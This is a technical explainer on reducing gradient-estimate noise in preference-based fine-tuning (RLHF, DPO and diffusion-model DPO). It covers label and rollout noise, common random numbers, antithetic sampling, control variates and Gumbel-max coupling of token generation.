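# Variance reduction for noisy gradients in preference-based fine-tuning

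## How preference training estimates its gradients, and where the noise comes from

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training language models and image generators. The model can already write fluent text or draw plausible pictures, and this stage shifts it towards the outputs that people prefer. The training data consists of comparisons in which a person looks at two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Direct preference optimization (DPO), published in 2023, learns from the same comparisons without reinforcement learning.

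Both methods improve the model by small steps along a gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the training objective improves fastest. The exact gradient is an average over all the data and, in RLHF, over every text the model might write. Nobody can compute that average, so training code uses a gradient estimator, a random quantity computed from a small sample. Each step therefore combines the exact gradient with an error that depends on which sample was drawn.

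Variance reduction removes some of that noise without requiring a bigger sample. The main tools are common random numbers, control variates and coupling, which all make random errors cancel. How much they can help depends on where the noise comes from, which differs a good deal between RLHF, DPO and the versions of DPO for diffusion models (models that generate by gradually undoing random corruption).

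### From comparisons to a reward

The model being trained is usually called the policy. It is a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over outputs $y$ given a prompt $x$, with parameters $\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before fine-tuning. A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt, a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$.

People disagree with each other, and with themselves on another day, so the comparisons need a probabilistic model. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It assigns each output a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap:

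$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has about a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change these probabilities (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), and DPO depends on this property.

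RLHF first fits a reward model to the comparisons, by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. It then trains the policy to maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over outputs sampled from the policy. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as the two diverge, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could shift toward unusual outputs on which the reward model is no longer accurate.

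### The policy gradient

The trouble with $J$ is that $\theta$ determines which outputs turn up in the average. To handle this, fold the penalty into the reward by writing $R=r-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each prompt and output, so that $J$ is simply the mean of $R$. For one prompt, the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta R=\sum_y R\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta+\sum_y\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta R .$$

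The last sum equals $-\beta\sum_y\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=-\beta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta$. Probabilities always add up to 1, so this is zero. In the other sum, replace $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$ by $\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, and the policy-gradient identity appears:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

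This gradient is an average over the policy's own outputs, so we can estimate it from a sample. We generate rollouts (complete outputs sampled from the policy during training), score them, and average $R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. The estimate is known to be noisy, which Lambert attributes to the small number of rollouts and the randomness of generation. Sparse rewards add to the noise because scores of 0 and 1 are further apart than scores clustered in the middle of the range.

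### The DPO loss and its gradient

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around the rollouts. The RLHF objective has a known maximiser,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over all possible outputs, which is hopeless. But solve the equation for the reward instead:

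$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}=\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The troublesome term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for winner and loser, and Bradley–Terry ignores shared constants. It cancels. Write $G_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the log-probability that an output has gained over the reference model. What remains is the preference score,

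$$s_\theta=\beta\,\big(G_\theta(y_w)-G_\theta(y_l)\big),$$

and the DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry fit with this score in place of the reward gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(s_\theta)\big].$$

For the gradient, the derivative of $-\log\sigma(s)$ with respect to $s$ is $-\sigma(-s)$, and the frozen reference model contributes nothing to $\nabla_\theta s_\theta$. Hence

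$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-s_\theta)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

A gradient descent step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(-s_\theta)$ weights each pair's gradient. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every pair has a score of 0 and a weight of one half. The weight is about 0.02 for a pair with a score of 4, and about 0.98 for a pair that the policy ranks badly wrong, with a score of −4. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight can make the language model degenerate.

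An ordinary language model generates one token at a time, and the log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. DPO training can therefore compute the gradient for any given pair exactly, without sampling. The only approximation is that each step uses a batch of pairs instead of the whole population of possible pairs.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Let $\hat g$ be an estimator of the exact gradient $g$. Its bias is $\mathbb{E}[\hat g]-g$, and an estimator with zero bias is unbiased. Since a gradient is a long vector, its variance needs a convention. The usual one, which *VI-CuRL* (2026) also adopts, is the trace of the covariance matrix, i.e. the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. Mean squared error combines the two:

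$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g-g\|^2=\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]-g\|^2+\operatorname{Var}(\hat g).$$

Averaging $n$ independent copies of the estimate divides its variance by $n$ and doesn't change its bias. More compute can therefore always reduce the variance, but inefficiently, since halving the typical random error takes four times as many samples.

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that low-variance gradients allow larger steps and may therefore reduce the number needed. *Demystifying SGD with Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) quantifies the effect of variance for strongly convex (bowl-shaped) objectives. The number of steps needed to reach error $\epsilon$ grows like $\log(1/\epsilon)$ with exact gradients, but roughly like $1/\epsilon$ with noisy ones, in proportion to the variance. The loss of a large language model is not strongly convex,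 so these rates illustrate how variance slows training but don't predict how many steps fine-tuning will take.

Noise can also cause bias when it passes through a nonlinear function. Suppose a pair's true preference score is 2, but the training code has only a noisy estimate that is 0 or 4 with equal probability. The estimate is unbiased, but the resulting DPO weight is not. The correct weight is $\sigma(-2)\approx 0.12$, while the average of $\sigma(0)$ and $\sigma(-4)$ is about 0.26. The pair therefore gets more than twice the correct weight on average, and a bigger batch of such pairs doesn't remove this bias.

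### Four sources of noise

The law of total variance splits a variance according to what is already known. For any random quantity $A$ that enters the estimator,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)=\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g\mid A]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\hat g\mid A)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the noise due to $A$, and the second is the noise that remains once $A$ is fixed. Applying the law again to the remainder separates out one source at a time. Preference training has four sources: the data (which prompts and pairs land in the batch), the labels, the rollouts, and the internal draws that some models need to evaluate a likelihood.

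Data noise arises because different batches contain different prompts. A batch with many coding questions moves the parameters in a different direction from one with many poetry prompts.

Label noise comes from the annotator. Under Bradley–Terry a label is a weighted coin flip, and for DPO its contribution has a neat closed form. Take two outputs, let $p$ be the chance that an annotator picks $y_1$, let $s$ be the preference score with $y_1$ as winner, and let $d=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)$. If $y_1$ wins, the gradient is $-\beta\sigma(-s)\,d$. If $y_2$ wins, it is $+\beta\sigma(s)\,d$. These differ by exactly $\beta d$ whatever the score, so

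$$\text{mean}=-\beta\,(p-\sigma(s))\,d,\qquad \text{label variance}=\beta^2\,p(1-p)\,\|d\|^2 .$$

Consider a pair on which 70% of annotators would agree, at the start of training, when $\sigma(s)=0.5$. The squared length of the mean gradient is $0.04\,\beta^2\|d\|^2$ and the label variance is $0.21\,\beta^2\|d\|^2$, more than five times as much. It gets worse with success: when the policy has matched the annotators, $p=\sigma(s)$, the mean is zero and all that a single label contributes is noise. (In one pass through the data each step meets fresh coin flips. On a second pass the same flips come back, and the policy starts to fit them.)

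Rollout noise belongs to RLHF. *VI-CuRL* separates it from data noise for policy gradients, as "action variance" within a prompt and "problem variance" across prompts, with a further term because that method trains on only part of the prompts. The split has a direct use. Suppose a batch holds $B$ rollouts, $m$ for each prompt. With independent draws the variance is

$$\frac{m\,V_{\text{prompt}}+V_{\text{rollout}}}{B},$$

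so eight rollouts on each of a few prompts are noisier than one rollout on each of many. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) likewise predicts a penalty for concentrating a fixed rollout budget on fewer prompts. The prediction assumes a fixed baseline, the reference reward that RLHF subtracts from each score. Many RLHF systems compute the baseline from the other rollouts for the same prompt, which gives them a reason to pay the penalty.

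Internal noise arises when a model cannot compute its own likelihoods and a substitute has to be estimated by sampling. For diffusion models, the substitute is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). A masked-diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in hidden tokens, draws random timesteps and masks to estimate it, while an image diffusion model draws timesteps and Gaussian noise. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the law of total variance to DPO for masked-diffusion models and splits the variance into one term for the preference data and another for the internal draws. Ordinary DPO has only the data term, which in this decomposition includes the labels.

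Kim and colleagues study the general case of $b$ examples with $m$ internal draws each. With independent draws, their bound on the variance has the form $\sigma^2/(mb)+\tau^2/b$, where $\sigma^2$ measures the internal noise and $\tau^2$ the differences between examples. At a fixed budget $m\times b$, only the $\tau^2$ term can change, so they advise using more examples rather than more draws per example. However, their analysis assumes an unbiased gradient for each example, and the sigmoid in DPO breaks that assumption. The resulting bias shrinks with more draws per pair but not with more pairs, which can justify departing from their advice.

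The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Data | Labels | Rollouts | Internal draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, ordinary language model | yes | yes | no | no |
| RLHF, policy training | yes (prompts) | only through the frozen reward model | yes | no |
| DPO, masked-diffusion language model | yes | yes | no | timesteps and masks |
| DPO, image diffusion model | yes | yes | no | timesteps and Gaussian noise |

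Some of this noise is avoidable, meaning that a better sampling scheme can remove it with the same compute and without changing the target, the exact gradient that training tries to follow. Masked-diffusion VRPO (variance-reduced preference optimization), the method of Zhu and colleagues, uses eight internal draws per likelihood instead of one. This takes roughly eight times the computation, so the noise it removes is not avoidable in this sense. VRPO also removes avoidable noise, by spreading a given number of draws over more timesteps and using the same draws for the policy and the reference model, which requires no additional sampling. For image diffusion, *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a DPO loss that corrupts winner and loser with the same Gaussian noise, also without extra computation. Noise removed by discarding the noisiest prompts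 doesn't count as avoidable, even if the variance falls, because discarding them changes what the policy learns from.

Kim and colleagues prove that reshuffling the data and going through it in order beats drawing each batch independently, at least on bowl-shaped objectives. Zhu and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they call the noise from sampling preference data irreducible. But training code almost always shuffles already, so there is little left to gain from this.

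### Noise in the gradient and spread in the rewards

"Variance" has another meaning in this literature. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define reward variance as the variance of the reward over the policy's outputs for one prompt, and warn in a footnote against confusing it with the variance of gradient estimates. The difference in reward between two rollouts for the same prompt is called the reward contrast, and reward variance equals half its average square. These differences provide the training signal. If a policy solves a maths problem every time, or never, all its rollouts get the same reward, which gives no basis for reinforcing some over others.

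Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance makes the RLHF objective flat. The time the policy needs to gain a given amount of reward grows at least as fast as the average reward variance to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. A reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly but give them nearly equal rewards, and the policy then learns more slowly than it would from a less accurate model with wider gaps. The proofs assume exact gradients, so the slowdown does not come from sampling noise, and reducing gradient variance cannot remove it. Their experiments, on models of up to 8 billion parameters with ordinary sampled gradients, show the same dependence on reward variance.

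Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, measured the effect in training runs for language-model agents. They sorted prompts by reward variance into six equal groups and recorded the size of the gradient in each. The part from the task reward grew steadily with reward variance. The part from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output was the same in every group, so it dominated the update on low-variance prompts. They link this to a failure they call template collapse, in which the model's reasoning still looks varied but no longer depends on the question. They count the penalty's effect on the gradient as noise, which is a loose use of the word because the effect has a definite direction and more samples would not average it away.

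A prompt can produce noisy gradients even when all its outputs earn the same reward. Suppose every output earns a reward of exactly 1 and there is no KL penalty. The exact policy gradient is then $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$, which is zero. But the estimate from a single rollout is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is generally not zero, so the update reinforces whichever output was sampled. Subtracting a baseline of 1 removes this noise, but the prompt still provides no learning signal. A similar problem occurs in DPO when annotators split evenly on a pair. At the start of training, the mean gradient for that pair is zero, while the label variance, $0.25\,\beta^2\|d\|^2$, is at its maximum because $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p=0.5$.

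## Common random numbers, control variates and coupling defined

Preference training involves many subtractions. The DPO preference score, for example, subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's for each response, then subtracts the losing response's difference from the winning response's. When both sides of a subtraction contain sampling noise, part of the noise can cancel, and how much cancels depends on how the code draws its random numbers. The techniques for controlling this cancellation come from computer simulation and are much older than language models.

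### Common random numbers

The method of common random numbers uses the same random draws for two quantities when the aim is to estimate their difference. For example, a simulation might compare two supermarket checkout layouts to see which has shorter queues. If each layout is simulated with its own random customers, one can look worse only because its day was busier. Using the same customers for both layouts removes this source of error.

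Let $A$ and $B$ be the two quantities, and write $a$ and $b$ for their deviations from their means. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\mathbb{E}\big[(a-b)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}[a^2]+\mathbb{E}[b^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[ab]=\operatorname{Var}A+\operatorname{Var}B-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

Independent draws make the covariance of $A$ and $B$ zero, so the variance of $A-B$ is the sum of their variances. Sharing draws changes the covariance but not the distribution of $A$ or of $B$, so the mean of $A-B$ stays the same.

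If two estimates each have a variance of 100, their difference has a variance of 200 when the draws are independent. If sharing random numbers gives the estimates a correlation of 0.95, their covariance is 95 and the variance of the difference drops to 10. Independent draws would need twenty times as many samples to match that. But if sharing produces a correlation of −0.5, the variance rises to 300, which is worse than with independent draws.

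So the correlation has to be positive. One sufficient condition is that $A$ and $B$ both increase, or both decrease, as each underlying random number increases. *CORD* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves another guarantee. It trains a small network that controls the order in which a masked-diffusion language model fills in its hidden tokens, then compares several randomly drawn settings of that network on one prompt, using the same token-sampling noise $u$ for each. If $m(u)$ is the average reward over all settings for a given $u$, sharing $u$ lowers the variance of the difference between two rewards by exactly $2\operatorname{Var}(m(u))$, which cannot be negative.

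That guarantee holds only when both settings come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a policy and its reference model. But the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference, so on shared draws their initial likelihood estimates are identical and have a correlation of 1. The correlation can fall as training moves the policy away from the reference.

### Antithetic sampling, and a mix-up of names

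For an average, the sign of the covariance term flips:

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac{A+B}{2}\Big)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}A+\operatorname{Var}B+2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)}{4}.$$

Antithetic sampling uses negatively correlated draws, so that an error in one tends to offset an error in the other. If each draw has a variance of 100, the average of two independent draws has a variance of 50. A correlation of −0.5 lowers that to 25, while a correlation of 0.95 raises it to 97.5, so the second draw barely reduces the variance.

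Classic antithetic sampling pairs a uniform random number $U$ between 0 and 1 with $1-U$. The correlation between $U^2$ and $(1-U)^2$ is −0.875, so estimating the mean of $U^2$ by averaging the two gives one eighth of the variance of averaging two independent draws. For a masked-diffusion model, the natural antithetic partner of a mask is its complement, which hides exactly the tokens the first mask left visible.

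Common random numbers use positive correlation to reduce the variance of a difference, while antithetic sampling uses negative correlation to reduce the variance of an average. Some recent work on diffusion language models confuses the two names. Zhu and colleagues use the same timesteps and masks for the policy and the reference model. This is a standard case of common random numbers, but they call it antithetic sampling, even though their theorem assumes that the two estimates are positively correlated. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) also calls shared masks antithetic sampling and attributes the gain to negative correlation.

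The name "antithetic" can be defended, because the difference $A-B$ is the sum of $A$ and $-B$, which are negatively correlated when $A$ and $B$ are positively correlated. But a programmer who takes the name literally, and gives the policy one mask and the reference model its complement, could end up with more variance than independent masks would produce. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) shares draws in the same way and correctly attributes the benefit to positive covariance. Zhou and colleagues use the standard name for sharing draws.

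### Control variates

A control variate is a quantity that is correlated with the one you want to estimate and whose mean you already know. Suppose you want the average weight of the pupils in a school and can weigh only fifty of them, but the school has everyone's height on file. Height can then serve as the control variate. If your fifty are 2 cm taller on average than the whole school, and pupils weigh about 0.9 kg more per extra centimetre, you would subtract 1.8 kg from your estimate.

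In general, let $A$ be the estimator and $C$ the control variate, with known mean $\mu$. The corrected estimator is

$$A_c=A-c\,(C-\mu).$$

The bracket averages to zero, so $A_c$ has the same mean as $A$ for any fixed coefficient $c$. Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A_c)=\operatorname{Var}A-2c\operatorname{Cov}(A,C)+c^2\operatorname{Var}C.$$

This is a parabola in $c$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best coefficient, and substituting it back gives the variance that remains:

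$$c^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,C)}{\operatorname{Var}C},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(A_{c^*})=(1-\rho^2)\operatorname{Var}A,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $A$ and $C$. At $\rho=0.9$ only 19% of the variance remains, but at $\rho=0.5$ it is still 75%. A correlation of −0.9 is as good as one of 0.9, because the best coefficient simply becomes negative. The parabola is also symmetric around $c^*$, so a coefficient twice too large removes nothing, and anything beyond that adds noise.

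In RLHF the commonest control variate is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, whose mean over the policy's own outputs is zero, with the baseline as its coefficient.

### Rao–Blackwellisation

Rao–Blackwellisation replaces part of the sampling with an exact average. Suppose an estimator $h(X,Y)$ depends on two random quantities, and we can compute its average over $Y$ for any value of $X$. Replacing $h(X,Y)$ with this conditional average, $\mathbb{E}[h\mid X]$, leaves the mean unchanged. By the law of total variance, it also reduces the variance by $\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(h\mid X)]$, the noise that remains once $X$ is fixed. This term is never negative, so the variance cannot increase.

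For a preference pair on which 70% of annotators would agree, averaging the DPO gradient over the two possible labels, with weights 0.7 and 0.3, would remove all the label variance. But this requires knowing the 70% figure, which can't be determined from a single label.

A language model computes the probability of every possible next token at each position, so code can average over the next token exactly, as some estimators of the KL penalty do. It cannot do this for whole texts because there are too many of them. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already gives ten billion possible two-token continuations.

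### Coupling

Sharing draws is easy when both quantities use them in the same way, as two models do when they read the same masked text. It is less obvious what to share when each model writes its own text. The concept of a coupling covers both cases. A coupling of two distributions $p$ and $q$ is any joint distribution of a pair $(X,Y)$ in which $X$ has marginal distribution $p$ and $Y$ has marginal distribution $q$. Independent sampling, common random numbers and antithetic sampling are all couplings. The mean of a difference such as $h_1(X)-h_2(Y)$ is the same under every coupling, but the variance can be very different.

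For tokens, a natural aim is to make $X$ and $Y$ agree as often as possible. No coupling can exceed

$$P(X=Y)=\sum_i\min(p_i,q_i)=1-\mathrm{TV}(p,q),$$

where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. A coupling that reaches this limit is a maximal coupling.

The obvious way to share randomness, using the same uniform random number $u$ for both models in inverse-transform sampling, often produces much less agreement than is possible. Inverse-transform sampling divides the interval from 0 to 1 into consecutive stretches, one for each token and as long as its probability, and picks the token whose stretch contains $u$. Suppose the vocabulary is red, green, blue and grey, in that order, and one model assigns probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 while the other assigns 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The total variation distance is 0.2, so the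 models could agree 80% of the time. With a shared $u$ they agree only 40% of the time, because the stretches for red overlap on a length of 0.2, those for grey also on 0.2, and those for green and blue not at all.

The method fell short of the full 80% because moving 0.2 of probability from red to grey displaced everything in between. Listing grey directly after red would have given 80%, so the result depends on the arbitrary order of the vocabulary. The method does much better for quantities with a meaningful order. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) notes that a shared uniform draw gives the lowest possible variance when $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both monotone.

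Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, measured the loss of agreement on synthetic distributions. With 32 tokens and a total variation distance of about 0.18, a shared uniform draw gave the same token from both distributions 41% of the time, when 82% was possible. At the same distance but with vocabularies of up to 100,000 tokens, agreement fell as low as 0.4%. The experiments used no language model, and Mahale warns that every result except the limit $1-\mathrm{TV}$ depends on the vocabulary size and on how the distributions differ.

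### Gumbel-max sampling, token by token

Gumbel-max sampling avoids the dependence on order by giving every token its own noise. For each token $i$, draw a uniform number $u_i$, compute the Gumbel noise $g_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$, and pick the token with the largest value of $\log p_i+g_i$. This samples exactly from $p$. To couple two models, use the same $g_i$ for both. Lorberbom and colleagues derive the probability that both then pick token $i$:

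$$P(X=Y=i)=\Big[\sum_{j}\max\{p_j/p_i,\;q_j/q_i\}\Big]^{-1},$$

where the sum runs over all tokens, including $i$ itself.

Here is how the sampling schemes compare for the four colours.

| Sampling scheme | Chance that both models pick the same token |
|---|---|
| Independent draws | 24% |
| Shared uniform draw | 40% |
| Shared Gumbel noise | 73% |
| Maximal coupling | 80% |

Shared Gumbel noise always achieves at least half of the best possible agreement, and it is optimal when there are only two possible tokens. Lorberbom and colleagues also prove that if each model's token is computed from shared noise without using the other model's probabilities, agreement will fall short of the maximum for some pair of distributions, even with only three possible tokens. A maximal coupling therefore needs both distributions when the tokens are drawn.

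Gumbel-max also has a useful property called counterfactual stability. If one model samples token $i$, the other samples a different token $j$ only if its probability of $j$ relative to $i$ is higher than the first model's. For example, if the first model gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40% and samples "yes", a second model that gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30% will also sample "yes".

For whole texts, the code draws fresh Gumbel noise at each position and shares it between the models. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, did this with two versions of one text. Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra searching for a magical island. They changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence and regenerated the rest with the same noise. The next sentence was identical, but then the stories diverged. Lyra ends up without her crew and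 family, while Maeve gets her lost love back.

The agreement decays because a language model's next-token probabilities depend on all the preceding text. Once the texts differ by one word, the models' distributions move apart and further disagreements become more likely. An extra word in one text also shifts its later positions, so the shared noise no longer applies to the same point in the sentence. Even without this feedback, two texts with a 98% chance of agreeing at each token have a 36% chance of still being identical after 50 tokens and a 13% chance after 100.

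Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B each answer 2,000 questions. They made two altered versions of every answer, each with one token changed, and had the model regenerate the text after that token. With both models, the regenerated text stayed closer to the original when the researchers reused the original noise than when they drew new noise. This held even with top-k and top-p sampling, which discard unlikely tokens and so lose the stability guarantee.

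### Coupled generation in model evaluation

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, tested how much this saves when comparing models. Their main experiments used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and three compressed versions of the largest. Each model answered every benchmark question ten times with different random seeds. In the coupled condition, the models shared their seeds, and thus their Gumbel noise, which required no extra computation.

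The goal was to estimate the difference in accuracy between two models, so the identity for common random numbers applies directly. On university-level computer science questions, comparing the 1B and 3B models to within an error of about 0.034 took 40% fewer samples with coupling. For sufficiently similar models, the reduction reached 75%. On mathematics and programming tasks, some less similar pairs had no positive correlation, and coupling did not reduce the number of samples needed.

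The multiple-choice savings are less useful than they look, because when the answer is a single letter, the code can read off the probability of the correct letter without sampling, which is Rao–Blackwellisation. Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge this for questions with two possible answers, and it holds for four as well. Longer answers don't allow this, and the savings there depended on the models being closely related, as the policy and its reference model usually are in preference training.

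In their other experiment, six models answered 500 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o judged pairs of answers, with ties allowed. With independent sampling, the 8B model and its 8-bit compressed version shared first place, with average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With coupling, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, the original model was alone in first place, and the judge declared 24% more ties between the two.

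Coupling can change a win rate. Suppose two models give the better of two possible answers 60% and 70% of the time. With independent sampling, the weaker model wins 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of comparisons and the stronger one wins 28%. With Gumbel coupling, the stronger model gives the better answer whenever the weaker one does, so the weaker model never wins and the stronger one wins 10%. Coupling raises the share of ties from 54% to 90% but leaves the margin at 10 points.

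With three models, coupling can change the ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct an example with two prompts in which one model ranks last under independent sampling and first under coupling, even with infinitely many samples. They suggest that the randomness of generation may confound the apparent advantage of some models in existing evaluations. In their example, the coupled ranking matches the order of average accuracy (70%, 69.5% and 69%). A ranking by wins minus losses would also match that order under either sampling scheme, so the change in ranking comes at least partly from using a score that ignores losses.

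A coupling preserves the mean of a difference, but not the mean of a nonlinear function of both quantities, such as a win or the sigmoid in DPO. In the earlier example of a pair with a true preference score of 2, an error of plus or minus 2 more than doubled the average DPO weight. If shared draws reduce the error to plus or minus 0.2, the average weight is almost exactly right. Here the change is welcome because the weight has a correct value and coupling moves the average towards it.

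### Where each technique fails

Common random numbers don't reduce variance when the correlation is zero, and they increase it when the correlation is negative. Careless code can also make them fail. Setting the same seed is not enough if one run uses more random numbers than the other, so Mahale recommends tying each draw to its position in the process. The model's arithmetic must also be reproducible. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 supposedly deterministic answers to one prompt included 80 different versions because the server grouped requests differently.

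A single shared draw can also mislead. In one of Mahale's examples, an outcome depends half on a retrieved document and half on a tool call that follows the document nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise. If the shared noise makes the tool do the opposite, changing the document has no effect on the outcome. The document matters on average, but it takes many shared draws to see this.

Antithetic sampling fails for symmetric functions. If the quantity of interest is $(U-\tfrac12)^2$, then $U$ and $1-U$ give the same value, and the average of the pair has twice the variance of the average of two independent draws. An error of $\delta$ in a control variate's assumed mean $\mu$ biases the estimate by $c\,\delta$, and more samples won't remove this bias. Choosing $c$ from the same samples that it corrects can also introduce a bias, though usually a small one. Rao–Blackwellisation can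 take too much computation to be worthwhile. An exact average that takes ten times the computation of one sample has to remove 90% of the variance to match ten ordinary samples.

A further problem affects all of these techniques. The formulas above concern a single number, while training needs a gradient. When DPO uses estimated ELBOs $\hat B$, the gradient estimate for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\hat s)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\hat B_\theta(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\hat B_\theta(y_l)\big),$$

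where $\hat s$ is the estimated preference score. Sharing draws with the reference model makes $\hat s$ more accurate, and with it the weight $\sigma(-\hat s)$. But the reference model is frozen and contributes nothing to the vector in brackets, so its noise cannot cancel any of the noise there. The weight also always lies between 0 and 1, which limits the damage that even a wildly wrong score can do.

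Zhu and colleagues measured both variances in their experiments.

| Draws per likelihood | Variance of the preference score | Variance of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 4 timesteps, shared with the reference model | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 4 timesteps, not shared | 2183.7 | 10.6 |
| 1 timestep, shared with the reference model | 44.0 | 13.0 |

Sharing four timesteps cut the variance of the score about a thousandfold, but the variance of the gradient only about fourfold. The two measures can also rank sampling schemes differently. One shared timestep gave a score variance fifty times lower than four unshared timesteps did, but a higher gradient variance. The variance of the gradient is therefore the better measure for choosing a sampling scheme for training.

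## DPO on ordinary language models: how much noise is avoidable

On an ordinary language model, DPO has only two sources of noise: which pairs land in the batch and how the annotators happened to label them. Very little of this noise is strictly avoidable, meaning that it can be removed without extra resources and without changing the target. Most methods that reduce it choose different pairs, which also changes what the policy learns.

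### Cancellation within a pair

Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the winner's and the loser's log-probability. DPO uses their difference, so the identity for common random numbers applies:

$$\operatorname{Var}(g_w-g_l)=\operatorname{Var}g_w+\operatorname{Var}g_l-2\operatorname{Cov}(g_w,g_l),$$

where the covariance of two vectors is the sum of the covariances of their coordinates. If the policy writes two answers to a prompt independently, their gradients have zero covariance before the label sorts them into winner and loser. If the answers resemble each other, the covariance is usually positive and part of the noise cancels. Building pairs that differ only slightly is therefore a coupling of the data.

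When two answers share an opening, its contribution to the difference between their log-probability gradients cancels exactly, because a token's log-probability depends only on the token and the text before it. Suppose we sample two 100-token answers from the policy and each token's gradient has variance $v$. Token gradients within an answer are uncorrelated, because each has mean zero given the preceding text. The difference between the two answers' gradients therefore has variance $200v$ if the answers are independent, but only $40v$ if they share their first 80 tokens and then continue independently.

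*Playpen* (2025), which trains models on dialogue games, contains both kinds of data. One set has about 10,000 pairs, each made up of a successful and an unsuccessful whole dialogue that share only the starting position. The other has about 86,000 pairs that share the entire conversation up to a particular turn.

The cancellation can also remove signal. At the start of training, the mean DPO gradient for a pair is $-\beta(p-\tfrac12)\,d$, where $p$ is the chance that annotators prefer the first answer and $d$ is the difference between the two answers' log-probability gradients. For small reward gaps, $p-\tfrac12$ is about a quarter of the gap, so averaging over independent answers gives a multiple of the RLHF policy gradient without its penalty. If the answers share their first 80 tokens, the average contains only the part of that gradient from the last 20. This loses nothing useful if the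 answers differ in quality because of a sign error at token 81. But if both answers misread the question in their first sentence, training on the pair cannot correct the misreading.

DPO multiplies the difference $d$ by a factor that depends on both answers, so coupling the answers can change the target as well as the noise.

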